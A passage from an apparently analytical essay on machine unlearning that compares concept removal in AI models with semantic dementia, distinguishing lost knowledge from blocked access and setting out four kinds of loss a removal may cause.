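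Familiar and typical things lasted longest. The evidence is mostly descriptive, and only three patients made drawings at three different times, but it shows how a concept can be partly gone. The leak argument treats a concept as either gone or not gone, and a horse drawn with no mane or tail fits neither description.

Clinicians also have signs that help distinguish lost knowledge from blocked access. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, patients with an access problem may succeed with an item one time and fail the next, and cues help them a great deal. Lost knowledge is unavailable however the question is asked. RMU's effect in Peleg and colleagues' study looks like blocked access, since indirect questions still recovered most of the facts that direct questions no longer could. These signs aren't decisive, however, and *Semantic Dementia Shows both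 Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* finds that one disease can involve both problems.

The comparison with patients supports testing a model through several routes and checking whether its failures are consistent, but it doesn't support expecting models to lose general and specific knowledge in the same order as patients. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* reports that Warrington's patients lost specific features of meaning before general ones. Saha and colleagues' erasure of "vehicle", by contrast, left specific kinds such as cars and bicycles almost untouched.

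This difference is expected, because the disease weakens knowledge of nearly everything, while an erasure procedure acts on one chosen word. Many of the clinical tests also have no equivalent for a generator that takes only text and produces only pictures, because it can't point to an object or show how to use it.

### Four things that a removal may take

Much of the disagreement over whether a concept survived comes from treating four separate losses as one.

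| What the model loses | How it would show after removing "horse" | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| the word's route to the content | "a horse" no longer produces a horse | horses in response to jockey prompts |
| production | no prompt produces a horse, unless it practically specifies one | the ability to tell a horse from a donkey in a photograph |
| recognition | the model can't pick out the horses in a set of photographs | facts about horses, such as what they eat |
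| factual knowledge | the model can't answer questions about horses | pictures of horses |

If a model draws a horse when prompted for a jockey, and the retrained model used for comparison wouldn't, that is good evidence that the model can still produce horses. It is not evidence about whether the model could answer a question about horses. In a language model, factual knowledge can also survive after the word no longer retrieves it, as ShadowBench's name-masking test suggests.

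Which abilities a model should lose depends on the request. Someone who wants no horses in pictures needs the model to stop producing them, but may want the system to still recognize horses so that a filter can catch any that get through. A woman who asks to be forgotten needs the model to lose its factual knowledge of her and its ability to recognize her, even if it has never drawn her face.
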